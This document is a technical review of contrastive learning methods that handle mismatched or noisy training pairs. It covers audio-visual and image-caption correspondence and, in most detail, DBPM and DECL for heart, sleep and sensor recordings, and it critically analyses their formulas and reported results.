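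Training failed completely when Morgado and colleagues took more than about 65% of the soft target from the model's predictions instead of the true pairing. The minimum weight of 0.25 also limits the effect of the model's judgments, because pairs it rates poorly keep some influence on training. A warm-up improves the starting point but does not remove the circularity of judging pairs with the model they train, because the model learns its first cosines from the faulty pairs too.

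### Scores from outside the model

Emara, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not All Pairs Align* that the warm-up itself is the flaw, because a model trained to align every pair loses much of the information about how well each one matches. Its cosine similarities are therefore a poor basis for weights. Their method takes the scores from other models instead.

One model captions the pictures, and another captions the sound. A large language model then scores how well the captions agree, from 0 to 1, and the score becomes the pair's weight in InfoNCE. Emara and colleagues trained on 100,000 clips, each with five captions for the pictures and five for the sound, and averaged the scores of all 25 combinations.

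They kept a short warm-up only to adapt the encoders to the new data, since the scores do not depend on the warm-up. Afterward, the weights apply at first only to clips with very low scores. The threshold then rises to include better-matched clips, until every pair is weighted by its score.

When Emara and colleagues shuffled the soundtracks of 15% of the clips, the scores of those clips dropped clearly. Many untouched clips also had low scores. The weighting improved all three contrastive methods they tested at finding the right sound for a picture and the right picture for a sound.

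This removes the circularity, but the captions introduce other errors. In one of their examples, the pictures show a man swinging a golf club, the sound caption mentions only a male voice speaking, and the score is 0.23. The caption leaves out what the man is talking about, so a golf commentary and a conversation about something else would get the same score. Morgado and colleagues found the same mistake with narrated videos. A transcript of the speech might fix it.

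### Images with the wrong caption

Datasets of images and captions from the web have the same fault, which researchers call noisy correspondence. In Conceptual Captions, which has about 3.3 million such pairs, 3% to 20% of the captions do not fit their images. Most methods for handling it start from the model's losses, as small-loss selection does.

*PCSR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) splits the training pairs into three groups instead of two. After a warm-up of five or ten epochs, it fits two overlapping bell curves to the losses of all the pairs and treats pairs that probably belong to the low-loss curve as clean.

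The remaining pairs go through a further test that uses only the image. A classifier trained on the clean pairs sorts images into 256 categories that it forms without human labels. For each suspect pair, Liu and colleagues count how often the classifier has put the image in each category over the epochs so far. The score is the count for the most common category minus the count for the second most common. An image put in one category eight times and in another once scores 7, while an image with counts of four and three scores 1.

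Pairs that score at or above a threshold are "refinable", and the rest are "ambiguous". The threshold shifts during training to meet a target share of pairs used, which rises from 40% to 90%. A refinable pair gets a new caption, taken from the clean pair whose caption has the most similar category prediction. An ambiguous pair keeps its caption, but part of its training uses generalised cross-entropy, the robust loss that RINCE resembles.

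Liu and colleagues tested this on Flickr30K, a set of 31,000 photographs with five captions each, after randomly mismatching some of the training pairs. The figures show how often the top-ranked caption for a photograph was correct. SGR is the underlying network with no protection against mismatches. NCR was the first method designed for noisy correspondence, and CREAM is a later one that also uses three groups.

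| Mismatched pairs | SGR | NCR | CREAM | PCSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61.2% | 73.5% | 77.4% | 78.7% |
| 40% | 47.2% | 75.3% | 76.3% | 76.6% |
| 60% | 28.7% | 68.7% | 70.6% | 72.8% |
| 80% | 13.7% | 1.4% | 58.7% | 63.1% |

With 80% of pairs mismatched, NCR did much worse than the unprotected network, probably because its early split put many wrong pairs in the clean group and training then reinforced the mistake. PCSR also uses its own losses for the first split but still reached 63.1%, so relying on them doesn't always cause a collapse. Random mismatches are easier to handle because only the correct pairs follow a consistent pattern, even when they are a minority.

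PCSR's lead shrank to 0.7 percentage points on real errors. After training on 150,000 images from Conceptual Captions, it ranked the right caption first 43.7% of the time, against 43.0% for the best earlier method. On Flickr30K, most of its performance came from the ordinary step of separating out the clean pairs. With 60% of pairs mismatched, six retrieval percentages summed to 473.6 after training on the clean group alone and 480.5 after adding the other two groups, a gain of a little over one point per measure.

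*Intra-Modal Neighbors Never Lie* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the circularity more directly by training two networks side by side. Each network stores the pairs it rates most reliable, and the other network uses them to correct suspect pairs, so neither relies on its own stored examples.

To correct a mismatched pair, the method finds the images in the other network's store that are most similar to the pair's image and combines their captions' vectors into a new target. It uses the image because a photograph of a golden retriever with the caption "a sleeping cat" still resembles other photographs of dogs. Morgado and colleagues' neighbour prediction relied on the same idea, that a mismatch between two kinds of data leaves the similarities within each kind mostly intact. The new method outperformed earlier ones on Flickr30K, MS-COCO and Conceptual Captions. But both networks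 learn from the same pairs, so both could learn an error that recurs across the dataset, such as one wrong caption attached to many similar images.

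## Heart, sleep and movement recordings: finding bad pairs from their loss history

The methods for dubbed videos and wrong captions look for pairs that match badly. In heart, sleep and movement recordings, a pair can also be bad because it matches too well, as when both views contain the same interference. Lan and colleagues designed Dynamic Bad Pair Mining (DBPM) to catch both kinds. It records each pair's loss throughout training, treats pairs with unusually low average loss as noisy and those with unusually high average loss as faulty, and reduces the weight of both. Both rules follow the loss patterns in the simulated waves.

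When Lan and colleagues added DBPM to six contrastive methods, the average score rose in 34 of 36 comparisons on real recordings and stayed the same in the other two. But most of the gains were smaller than the variation between repeated runs, and the experiments do not show whether the pairs that DBPM discounts are actually bad.

### From loss history to weight

In every epoch, DBPM makes two new views of each recording and computes their InfoNCE loss. After a warm-up period of ordinary training, it also takes these steps in each epoch e:

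1. For each recording, it averages the losses from all earlier epochs: m = (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₑ₋₁) / (e − 1).
2. It computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of these averages over all the recordings.
3. It sets a low threshold, μ − aσ, and a high threshold, μ + bσ. The engineer chooses a and b, usually between 1 and 3.
4. If a recording's average m lies between the thresholds, its current pair keeps a weight of 1. Otherwise the weight is

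w = 1/(σ√(2π)) × e^(−(L − μ)² / (2σ²))

where L is the pair's loss in the current epoch. DBPM multiplies the loss by this weight before updating the encoder.

The formula gives the height of a bell curve centred on μ, so a loss far from μ gets a low weight. DBPM uses a recording's loss history to determine whether to discount it, and the current loss to determine by how much.

DBPM stores each pair's loss before weighting it. Otherwise, a faulty pair with a weight of 0.05 would add a tiny loss to its history, and its average loss would drift towards the low threshold.

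DBPM adds little memory or computing time. It needs to store only one running average per recording, which takes about 27 kilobytes for 13,715 heart recordings. In the tests, it added at most 2.6 megabytes of memory, and at most about 1.5 seconds per epoch on heart recordings.

For example, suppose the average losses after four epochs have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a and b are both 2. The thresholds are then 1.0 and 3.0.

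| Recording | Losses in epochs 1 to 4 | Average | Loss in epoch 5 | Weight in epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.3, 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1 |
| Occasional hard positive | 1.8, 3.6, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.35 | 3.4 | 1 |
| Persistently faulty | 3.5, 3.3, 3.4, 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 0.045 |
| Noisy | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.071 |

In epoch 5, the hard positive has a larger loss than the faulty pair but keeps its full weight because its average loss is below 3.0. Applying the same thresholds to epoch 5 alone would discount both. If the faulty recording got well-matched views in epoch 5, with a loss of 2.1, its weight based on the average would be 0.78, so it could still contribute to training.

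The weight depends on the current loss, so a program should treat it as a constant when computing the gradient. Lan and colleagues' formulas do not specify whether to do this. If the gradient also passed through the weight, it would equal the unweighted gradient multiplied by w(1 − L(L − μ)/σ²). For the faulty recording in the table, this factor is −0.64, so training would push the two views apart.

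### When a discount becomes a bonus

The weight can exceed 1, although Lan and colleagues state that it lies between 0 and 1. The formula is a probability density, so the area under its curve is always 1, and a narrow enough curve must rise above 1. The table shows the weight for several values of σ.

| σ | Loss equal to μ | One standard deviation away | Two away | Three away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
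| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 1.99 | 1.21 | 0.27 | 0.022 |
| 0.05 | 7.98 | 4.84 | 1.08 | 0.089 |

When σ is below about 0.24, a suspect pair whose loss is one standard deviation from the mean gets more weight than a normal pair. This can happen even with a and b set to 2, because a recording whose average loss is beyond the threshold may have a current loss much closer to μ. A large σ lowers the weights of suspect pairs. At σ = 2, even a suspect pair whose current loss is exactly μ gets a weight below 0.2.

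Lan and colleagues do not report σ, so it is unclear whether any weight exceeded 1 in their experiments. The risk probably grows during training because σ measures the spread of averages, and random differences between epochs cancel out as the averages cover more epochs.

Dropping the factor 1/(σ√(2π)) would fix the problem, since the rest of the formula never exceeds 1. *Multi-modal Video Representation Alignment for Robust Self-supervised Driver Distraction Detection* (2026) describes another solution, which uses the cumulative normal curve, as Morgado and colleagues did for dubbed videos, to keep every weight between a chosen minimum and 1. But this solution discounts only pairs with low similarity, so it would not catch noisy pairs.

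The exact weight given to suspect pairs seems to matter little. Lan and colleagues compared the bell curve with a single fixed weight for all suspect pairs, in a simple InfoNCE system. On a set of movement recordings, accuracy was 82.95% without DBPM, 83.29% with the bell curve and 83.34% with a fixed weight of 0. On sleep recordings, the figures were 82.82%, 82.90% and 82.88%. More complicated weights, from a mixture of up to four bell curves, did no better.

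### Tests on four sets of recordings

Lan and colleagues used four public datasets of labelled recordings.

| Dataset | Recordings | Categories | Training recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL | Heart recordings (ECGs) from 18,885 patients | 44 diagnoses, 19 waveform features, 12 rhythms | 5,752 to 13,715, depending on the task |
| HAR | Wearable sensors on 30 people | 6 activities | 5,881 |
| Sleep-EDF | Overnight sleep recordings | 5 sleep stages | 25,612 |
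| Epilepsy | Brain activity of 500 people | Seizure or no seizure | 7,360 |

They added DBPM to three methods developed for images (SimCLR, MoCo and SimSiam) and three designed for time series (TS-TCC, TF-C and BTSF). They also tested the robust loss RINCE with every method except SimSiam, which has no negatives. They ran each version with five random seeds and tested the encoders by linear evaluation.

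The scores below are for the PTB-XL diagnosis task, each followed by its standard deviation across the five runs. The score is AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a recording with a given diagnosis above one without it, so guessing gives 50%.

| Method | Unchanged | With RINCE | With DBPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 80.50 ± 2.16 | 78.64 ± 3.63 | 81.56 ± 1.84 |
| MoCo | 76.41 ± 1.86 | 72.85 ± 1.79 | 77.32 ± 1.65 |
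| SimSiam | 65.95 ± 2.06 | not applicable | 67.00 ± 1.42 |
| TS-TCC | 77.34 ± 0.32 | 76.91 ± 0.22 | 77.46 ± 0.37 |
| TF-C | 71.31 ± 3.30 | 73.63 ± 2.92 | 74.04 ± 1.03 |
| BTSF | 69.48 ± 2.52 | 69.37 ± 2.31 | 73.32 ± 3.08 |

DBPM had the highest average with all six methods, but the differences are hard to distinguish from chance. SimCLR gained 1.1 points, but results vary enough that two sets of five runs of the same system would typically differ by about 1.3. BTSF gained 3.8 points, about twice the typical chance difference of 1.8, so that gain is more likely to be real.

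Across the six tasks (the three PTB-XL tasks and accuracy on the other datasets), the gain exceeded the unchanged method's standard deviation in only seven of the 36 comparisons. Four of the seven were with BTSF, including the two clearest gains. BTSF's accuracy rose from 72.75% to 74.37% on Sleep-EDF and from 84.24% to 85.70% on HAR, and in both cases the runs varied by less than a point.

Other gains were negligible. TS-TCC improved by at most 0.12 points on each heart task and did not change on Epilepsy. BTSF gained only 0.15 points at classifying heart rhythms, where its score varied by 3.6 points between runs.

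The consistent direction is better evidence than most of the individual gains, because a useless change would lower the score about half the time. But the 36 comparisons share datasets and possibly random seeds, so they are not 36 independent tests. If Lan and colleagues picked the best values of a and b for each dataset after seeing the test scores, that alone would also produce small gains almost everywhere.

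The choice of base method affected scores far more than DBPM did. On diagnosis, SimCLR without DBPM scored 80.50, while BTSF with DBPM scored 73.32. On Sleep-EDF, TS-TCC without DBPM reached 83.99%, almost ten points above BTSF with DBPM.

Lan and colleagues also report that DBPM makes results more stable from run to run, but their results are mixed. The standard deviation fell in some cases, such as from 2.57 to 0.47 for MoCo on heart rhythms, and rose in others, including BTSF on diagnosis and SimCLR on Sleep-EDF.

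They also plotted the 15 heart categories that improved most when they added DBPM to SimCLR, and concluded that bad pairs are more common in some kinds of recording. The plot is weak evidence for this, because the 15 largest changes out of dozens of categories would look like clear improvements even if all the changes were random.

### Why RINCE did worse

DBPM scored higher than RINCE in 25 of the 30 comparisons that included both. In the other five, the differences were small except for TS-TCC on HAR, where RINCE reached 88.76% and DBPM 88.11%. RINCE scored lower than the unchanged method in 16 of the 30, including a drop from 76.41 to 72.85 for MoCo on diagnosis.

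Lan and colleagues say this is because RINCE does nothing about noisy pairs, and because it discounts pairs based on each pair's current loss, which penalizes hard positives along with faulty pairs.

The second reason fits the results better. RINCE's accuracy fell furthest below the unchanged method's on heart recordings, where shuffling segments may produce many hard positives. On Sleep-EDF, its accuracy was within 0.4 points of the unchanged method's in four of five cases and 0.7 points lower in the fifth, with MoCo. If noisy pairs were the main problem, RINCE should have done especially badly on sleep recordings, which are Lan and colleagues' own example of a signal hidden by interference.

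RINCE's settings could also explain part of the gap, as they may have in Cui and colleagues' tests on photographs. Lan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.2 in the InfoNCE loss but do not report the value of q for RINCE.

### What the history adds

A single epoch's loss is an unreliable sign of a bad pair because each epoch uses new random views. Suppose a recording's loss varies by about 1 from epoch to epoch, and faulty recordings have losses 1 higher on average. The loss from one epoch barely separates faulty recordings from good ones. Averaged over 25 epochs, the loss varies by only about 0.2, so the difference of 1 is clear.

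Lan and colleagues measured this benefit by removing parts of DBPM and repeating the heart experiments with SimCLR. One version identified suspect pairs from their current loss alone. Another kept the loss history but gave every suspect pair a weight of 0.

| Task | SimCLR | DBPM without history | DBPM with zero weights | Full DBPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhythm | 80.18 | 79.94 | 80.54 | 80.89 |
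| Waveform features | 77.16 | 77.62 | 77.72 | 78.07 |
| Diagnosis | 80.50 | 81.54 | 81.21 | 81.56 |

Using the loss history added 0.95 points on rhythm, 0.45 on waveform features and 0.02 on diagnosis. Without it, the rhythm score was slightly below plain SimCLR's. All these differences are smaller than the standard deviations, which were about 4 points for rhythm and 1 to 2 for the other tasks. The ablation is therefore consistent with the argument for using the history, but does not prove it.

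Averaging can also hide faulty pairs, because DBPM keeps a loss history for each recording, not for each pair of views. Lan and colleagues' example of a faulty pair was a heart recording that lost an early beat during augmentation. Suppose that shuffling destroys this beat in three epochs out of ten, and that the loss is 4 in those epochs and 2 in the others. The average is 2.6, which is below the high threshold of 3.0 in the earlier example, so DBPM keeps all ten pairs at full weight, just as it would if the three faulty pairs were hard positives.

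This difficulty did not arise with the simulated waves, because the same pairs were faulty throughout training. Noise in an original recording also persists, whatever the augmentation, so loss histories should work better for finding noisy pairs than faulty ones.

DBPM also counts early epochs as much as recent ones in its average. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this choice. It pairs moments from long records and learns a weight for each pair based on the time between the two moments. The loss at first increased with the time gap, but after training it differed by only 1.4% between gaps. If recordings behave similarly, one that was hard to match only at the start would keep a raised average long after the encoder had learned to match it.

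The weights in that experiment reflected how hard the pairs were to align rather than how much information they carried about later behaviour. The same caution applies to DBPM, since a high average loss shows that a recording is hard to match, but we can't tell from it why.

A pair's loss history contains more information than its average. Lan and colleagues measured the variance of each pair's loss in the simulation, but DBPM does not use that variance. In research on wrong labels, *Learning Discriminative Dynamics with Label Corruption for Noisy Label Detection* identifies mislabelled examples from how training signals change over time.

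### Where to put the thresholds

Lan and colleagues tested each threshold separately with the simple InfoNCE system. The figures are mean accuracies (%), and the distances are in standard deviations from the mean loss.

| Thresholds in use | HAR | Sleep-EDF | Epilepsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.95 | 82.82 | 97.03 |
| High only, at 1 | 81.56 | 82.71 | 97.07 |
| High only, at 2 | 82.92 | 82.79 | 97.05 |
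| High only, at 3 | 82.95 | 82.83 | 97.04 |
| Low only, at 1 | 83.28 | 82.56 | 97.01 |
| Low only, at 2 | 83.02 | 82.87 | 97.04 |
| Low only, at 3 | 82.97 | 82.90 | 97.04 |

A strict high threshold lowered accuracy on HAR by 1.4 points. If the average losses follow a bell curve, as the weight formula assumes, about 16% of the recordings, or about 930 of the 5,881 in HAR, lie above a threshold one standard deviation over the mean. Lan and colleagues attribute the drop to losing normal pairs that would have helped the encoder. These pairs probably include many hard positives.

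The high threshold alone never raised accuracy by more than 0.04 points. The low threshold raised it by 0.33 points on HAR but lowered it by 0.26 on Sleep-EDF at the same setting. Lan and colleagues suggest that HAR contains more noisy recordings, but nobody has measured the noise, and the 0.33-point gain is small compared with the unchanged system's standard deviation of almost 2 points on HAR.

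The thresholds have another weakness. Suppose a share f of the recordings is faulty and these all have the same high loss, while the rest all have the same lower loss. The faulty recordings then lie √((1 − f)/f) standard deviations above the mean, no matter how far apart the two losses are.

| Share of faulty recordings | Distance above the mean |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4.4 standard deviations |
| 10% | 3.0 |
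| 20% | 2.0 |
| 30% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.0 |

With b set to 2, DBPM misses all the faulty recordings once they make up more than 20% of the data. Their losses raise the mean and standard deviation so much that the threshold ends up above those losses.

Faulty pairs can also keep DBPM from detecting noisy ones. In the simulated waves, a sixth of the pairs were faulty and another sixth noisy. If all the noisy series form one cluster, the illustrative losses worked out earlier are 4.14 for noisy pairs, 4.63 for normal pairs and 9.62 for faulty pairs. Across all pairs, the mean loss is 5.38 and the standard deviation is 1.90. Even with a = 1, the low threshold is 3.48, so DBPM would miss every noisy pair.

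If the noise instead identifies each series, a noisy pair's loss is 1.23, and DBPM catches it when a is 1. When a and b are both 2, DBPM misses both kinds of bad pair. The low threshold falls just below zero, and InfoNCE loss is never negative, while the high threshold rises to 9.80, above the losses of the faulty pairs. Real losses vary within each group, so the boundaries would be less sharp, but the best thresholds depend on how many recordings are bad. Lan and colleagues propose automatic threshold selection as future work.

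### Adding bad pairs on purpose

Lan and colleagues also tested DBPM in their experiment with a growing share of deliberately damaged pairs. Performance stayed higher with DBPM than without it on both the simulated data and Sleep-EDF.

This is the best evidence that DBPM helps by reducing the effect of bad pairs, since only the bad pairs changed, but it is indirect. Lan and colleagues knew which pairs they had altered, yet they report only classification performance, not how many of those pairs DBPM discounted or how many normal pairs it discounted by mistake. Accuracy could improve for another reason, such as less influence from extreme losses of any kind.

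Detection has not been tested on the original recordings, because no dataset labels which pairs are bad. Specialists could inspect a sample of the heart recordings that DBPM gives less weight to, much as Morgado and colleagues watched 100 suspect videos.

### Pairs that do not come from augmentation

Lan and colleagues studied only pairs made by augmentation, which excludes methods that use time to define pairs. TS2Vec, for example, takes two overlapping excerpts of a recording and matches the representations of the same moment in each. Augmentation still covers much of the field. *A Systematic Review of Contrastive Learning in Medical AI* cites a survey of 43 studies of medical time series, most of which used standard augmentations such as scaling, jittering and cropping.

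Time-based pairs can be faulty too. *Divide and Contrast* (2026) describes a method without augmentation that cuts a recording into blocks and pairs each block with the one before it. If a sleeper wakes between two blocks, the pair matches sleep with waking. This fault comes from the recording rather than a random augmentation, so it would recur in every epoch and a loss history might catch it. But changes in a sleeper's state may matter most to a doctor, so discounting these pairs could do harm.

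Other methods treat two recordings from the same patient as a positive pair. The review describes one, Patient Contrastive Learning of Representations, which was trained on more than 3.2 million ECGs. If a patient developed heart disease between two recordings, the pair would be faulty even without augmentation. Finding such pairs from their loss history would require tracking the loss of each pair of recordings. A patient with many recordings has many possible pairs, and each may appear too rarely to give a useful average loss.

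Engineers can also choose augmentations that cause fewer faulty pairs. *RL-BioAug* (2026) argues that applying the same augmentation to every brain recording can distort the patterns that identify sleep stages and seizures, so it chooses the type of augmentation based on the signal's state.

For heart recordings, *Domain Knowledge is Power* (2025) describes a safer form of shuffling. The method finds the tall spike in each heartbeat, uses the spikes to split the recording into single beats, and shuffles whole beats. This preserves the shape of an abnormal beat in both views but changes the order of the beats, so a view could still lose the pattern that identifies an irregular rhythm.

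## Noisy sensor signals: cleaning the views instead of discounting the pair

A heart recording full of interference often still contains a readable heartbeat, so a method that discounts the recording also learns less from the heartbeat. *Denoising-Aware Contrastive Learning for Noisy Time Series* (Zhou, Zha and colleagues, 2024) introduces DECL, which keeps such recordings and changes the views instead. It matches each recording with a cleaned copy and contrasts it with a noisier one.

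On heart, sleep and machine recordings, DECL was more accurate than six other methods, even when those methods were trained on cleaned data. Its main risk is that cleaning can remove part of the signal a doctor needs.

### How DECL makes its views

DECL uses ten standard cleaning methods. One is a band-pass filter, which removes frequencies outside a chosen range, and another is LOESS, which fits a smooth curve through neighbouring points. For each recording and cleaning method, DECL takes three steps:

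1. It cleans the recording. The result is the positive view.
2. It subtracts the cleaned copy from the recording, which leaves the noise that the method removed.
3. It amplifies this noise and adds it back to the recording. The result is the negative view.

The encoder turns the recording and both copies into vectors. Write s₊ for the cosine between the recording and its cleaned copy, s₋ for the cosine between the recording and its noisier copy, and t for the temperature. Then

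loss = −log( e^(s₊/t) / (e^(s₊/t) + e^(s₋/t)) ) − αr

The first part is InfoNCE with a single negative. In the second part, r is the cosine between the direction from the noisier copy to the recording and the direction from the noisier copy to the cleaned copy. This part rewards the encoder for placing the three vectors in order of noise. Zhou and colleagues set its weight, α, to 0.5.

The noise in a recording can no longer help the encoder match it with its positive, because the positive lacks that noise. The heartbeat doesn't help either, because the positive and the negative both contain it. An encoder that ignored noise would give the recording, the positive and the negative the same vector, and the first part of the loss would be log 2, or about 0.69. To lower that part of the loss, the encoder has to represent how noisy a recording is.

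DECL therefore relies on a second training task to represent the heartbeat. A transformer predicts the encoder's output for the next stretch of a recording from its output for the earlier part. The encoder could also make this task easy by producing an output that never changes. In principle, an encoder that represented only the noise level could do well on both tasks. DECL's accuracy on sleep stages suggests that it learns much more than that, although Zhou and colleagues did not compare it with an untrained encoder.

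### Choosing a cleaning method for each recording

No cleaning method suits every kind of noise, so DECL weights the ten methods separately for each recording. It passes each cleaned copy through the prediction task and measures the error. If e₁ to e₁₀ are the ten errors, the weight of method j is

wⱼ = (1/eⱼ) / (1/e₁ + … + 1/e₁₀)

The loss for a recording is the weighted sum of its ten losses. The weights favour the best method only mildly. If one method has half the error of the other nine, it gets 18% of the total weight and each of the others gets 9%.

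Random noise is hard to predict, so a low prediction error suggests that little noise remains. But a predictor can overfit and learn the noise in the raw recordings. To prevent this, DECL also adds random noise to each recording and trains the transformer to predict the encoder's output for the original from the noisier version. This step made the errors of raw and cleaned heart recordings, which were otherwise similar, easier to tell apart. In one recording with high-frequency noise, LOESS removed the noise well and got a large weight, while a method that left much of the noise got a small weight.

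### When prediction error misleads

Some evidence from heart recordings supports using this kind of reconstruction error as a sign of noise. *Automatic Detection of Atrial Fibrillation from Single-Lead ECG* describes a network that compresses and reconstructs each heartbeat. Its average reconstruction error identified noisy recordings with an AUC of up to 0.91, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

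But the error also rises when a signal is unfamiliar. In *Deep Learning Approach for Automatic Heartbeat Classification*, a network trained on one type of heartbeat had an error of about 0.1 on that type and 20 to 25 on a signal it had not learned. In *On the redundancy of denoising in electrocardiogram reconstruction*, Obianom, Jasim and colleagues (2026) trained a network to reconstruct missing channels of a recording, using normal hearts and varying amounts of added noise. The reconstruction's correlation with the true signal varied by only about 0.04 across noise levels, but was 0.871 for normal hearts and 0.590 for patients with a heart attack. The test on patients had only ten people in each group.

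DECL partly avoids this problem because it compares ten versions of the same recording. An irregular heartbeat raises the error of every version that keeps it, so the irregularity alone does not change the weights much. But a cleaning method that smooths the irregularity away produces output that is easier to predict, so it gets a larger weight than a method that preserves the abnormal beat. In the extreme case, a method that flattened the whole recording would have the lowest error.

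Two of the filters that Zhou and colleagues used on heart recordings remove frequencies below 3 Hz, a cut-off far above the usual limit. *Comparison of Motion Artefact Reduction Methods* cites a 1990 recommendation from the American Heart Association to set the cut-off at 0.05 Hz, or at most 0.67 Hz for digital filters that do not shift waves in time. The limit protects the ST segment, the stretch after the main spike of each heartbeat, whose height can indicate a heart attack.

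In *High-Bandpass Filters in Electrocardiography*, Buendía-Fuentes, Arnau-Vives and colleagues (2012) recorded electrocardiograms from 45 people without symptoms and found that a filter with a 0.5 Hz cut-off, applied in real time, changed the ST segment by a clinically significant amount in 42 of them. The filter distorted the segment by shifting the timing of the signal's slow waves, and the distortion disappeared when a computer corrected these shifts in the stored recording.

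Correcting the timing would not fix the problem with a 3 Hz cut-off, because that filter removes the slow waves themselves. At 55 beats per minute, it removes the three slowest waves in a heartbeat, which have frequencies of about 0.9, 1.8 and 2.7 Hz. All three heart datasets that Zhou and colleagues used have categories for ST changes. If DECL gives such a filter a large weight, the positive view lacks part of the ST segment and the negative view exaggerates it, so training pushes the encoder away from the feature that defines those categories.

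### Accuracy and ablations

Zhou and colleagues tested DECL on the Sleep-EDF sleep recordings, electrical signals from machines with damaged or undamaged bearings (FaultDiagnosis, three conditions), and three sets of heart recordings (CPSC18 with nine categories, PTB-XL with five and Georgia with six). The table gives accuracies (%) under linear evaluation with 10% of the labels, averaged over ten runs. CA-TCC, a contrastive method for time series, is one of the two strongest baselines.

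| Method | Sleep-EDF | FaultDiagnosis | CPSC18 | PTB-XL | Georgia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA-TCC, raw data | 63.9 | 78.1 | 40.8 | 52.3 | 52.1 |
| CA-TCC, best single cleaning method | 68.5 | 81.4 | 43.7 | 55.5 | 53.7 |
| CA-TCC, all cleaning methods combined | 63.7 | 79.8 | 41.2 | 53.1 | 52.4 |
| DECL | 71.7 | 82.8 | 45.0 | 57.4 | 55.4 |
| DECL without the direction term r | 70.2 | 81.5 | 44.0 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
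| DECL without added noise in prediction | 68.4 | 81.2 | 43.1 | 55.1 | 53.3 |
| DECL with equal weights | 67.6 | 80.8 | 42.7 | 54.9 | 53.0 |
| Prediction task only | 62.9 | 77.5 | 39.2 | 52.3 | 51.2 |

DECL beat the best rival on every dataset, by 1.3 to 3.1 points, and its results varied by less than half a point between runs. With 30% of the labels, its lead was 2.3 to 3.5 points. It also led by 1.4 to 3.1 points when Zhou and colleagues trained on one heart dataset and fine-tuned on another. The rivals had one advantage, because Zhou and colleagues gave each one the cleaning method that scored best on the dataset, while DECL chose its methods without labels.

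Most of that lead depends on the selection rule. With equal weights, or without the added noise that makes the prediction error informative, on all five datasets DECL did slightly worse than CA-TCC with one good cleaning method. The contrastive loss therefore adds little on its own if the cleaning methods are badly matched to the noise.

DECL's accuracy was low on heart recordings, and on Georgia much of its success may come from naming the most common category. Zhou and colleagues also report weighted F1, which averages a score for each category in proportion to its size and is low when a classifier neglects the smaller categories. A classifier that always named the most common category and had accuracy m would have a weighted F1 of 2m²/(1 + m). On Georgia, DECL had an accuracy of 55.4%, for which the formula gives 39.5%, and its weighted F1 was 40.4%. On PTB-XL, its weighted F1 was 49.3%,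 well above the 41.9% that the formula gives.

Zhou and colleagues then added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to three of the datasets. Every method lost accuracy, but DECL stayed ahead. On FordA, which has little noise of its own, DECL did about as well as its rivals at first and pulled ahead as the noise grew. The test favours DECL, which already trains on recordings with added Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise also varies independently from point to point, so smoothing removes it more easily than it removes eye movements from a brain recording.

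Cleaning may matter less when labels are plentiful. *Exploring Best Practices for ECG Pre-Processing in Machine Learning* (2023) compared three band-pass filters with raw data for heart classifiers trained on large, carefully curated datasets, and found no measurable difference in performance. A supervised network learns from labels which parts of the signal to ignore, while a contrastive encoder has only its views to learn from. A cleaner-looking signal is also not always more useful. In *Enhancing AI-Based ECG Delineation with Deep Learning Denoising Techniques* (2026), classical filters sometimes scored higher on measures of noise removal, but this did not consistently make the waves in a heartbeat easier to locate.

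### Removing noise or replacing it

Contrastive learning can also deal with noise by making it different in each view. *Breaking Noise Shortcuts in Self-Supervised Learning via Noise-Aligned View Generation* describes SEANA, which cleans each image and then adds fresh noise of the same kind to each view. Tests on 32,266 microscope images of cells separate the effects of the two steps, using linear evaluation accuracy for identifying seven stages of cell division.

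| Views | SimCLR | BYOL |
|---|---|---|
| Original noise in both | 46.9% | 63.4% |
| Cleaned | 47.3% | 59.6% |
| Cleaned, with fresh noise | 75.5% | 75.7% |

Cleaning alone hardly helped SimCLR and harmed BYOL. This may be because cleaning is imperfect and both views come from the same cleaned image, so they share any noise that remains. Adding fresh noise hides the leftover noise and encourages the encoder to ignore noise in general.

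The fresh noise has to resemble the real noise. In these images, the strength of the noise depends on brightness, so SEANA first learns a rescaling of brightness that makes the noise about equally strong everywhere. Without the rescaling, SimCLR still reached 74.2%, but BYOL fell to 46.5%. SEANA also assumes that the noise in each pixel is independent of its neighbours. Many sensor signals break this assumption, because an eye movement or a drifting electrode affects a long run of points. DECL does not need to model such noise, since it amplifies whatever the cleaning methods remove.

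*Ditch the Denoiser* (2025) describes a third approach, in which the model trains on cleaned images first and then on noisy ones. This approach still needs a reasonably good cleaning method, and the engineer has to choose when to switch.

### Protecting the meaningful frequencies

Cleaning the signal does not fix faulty pairs, because the augmentation causes the damage. *MantisV2* (2026) reports that the usefulness of time-series augmentations depends heavily on the dataset, and that they can remove the information that distinguishes the classes. In *FreRA*, Tian, Miao and Qian (2025) designed an augmentation that learns which parts of the signal to leave unchanged.

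FreRA uses the Fourier transform, which writes a recording as a sum of waves of different frequencies. A recording with 128 points has 65 of them. FreRA learns one importance score for each frequency and uses the same scores for every recording in the dataset. It makes a view as follows:

- It keeps each frequency unchanged with a probability that depends on its score: 88% for a score of 2, 50% for 0 and 12% for −2. Otherwise it removes the frequency.
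- If a score is below both zero and the average score, FreRA also adds that frequency back at a different strength. The lower the score, the stronger the added wave.

The original recording and this view form the positive pair. Training adjusts the scores and the encoder together to lower the InfoNCE loss. With that loss alone, FreRA would learn to keep every frequency, because the view would then equal the original, so Tian, Miao and Qian added a penalty on the share of frequencies kept.

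On three sets of movement recordings, FreRA reached 97.5%, 98.2% and 97.2%, against 96.7%, 97.1% and 95.9% for the next best method. Over 30 varied datasets, it averaged 75.4%, compared with 68.4% for the best of eleven standard augmentations, which included added noise and shuffled segments, and 75.1% for SoftCLT, the strongest recent method. FreRA is therefore a large improvement on standard augmentation but a small one on its best competitor. Choosing the protected frequencies at random lowered the average to 69.0%, which supports the claim that the learned scores matter.

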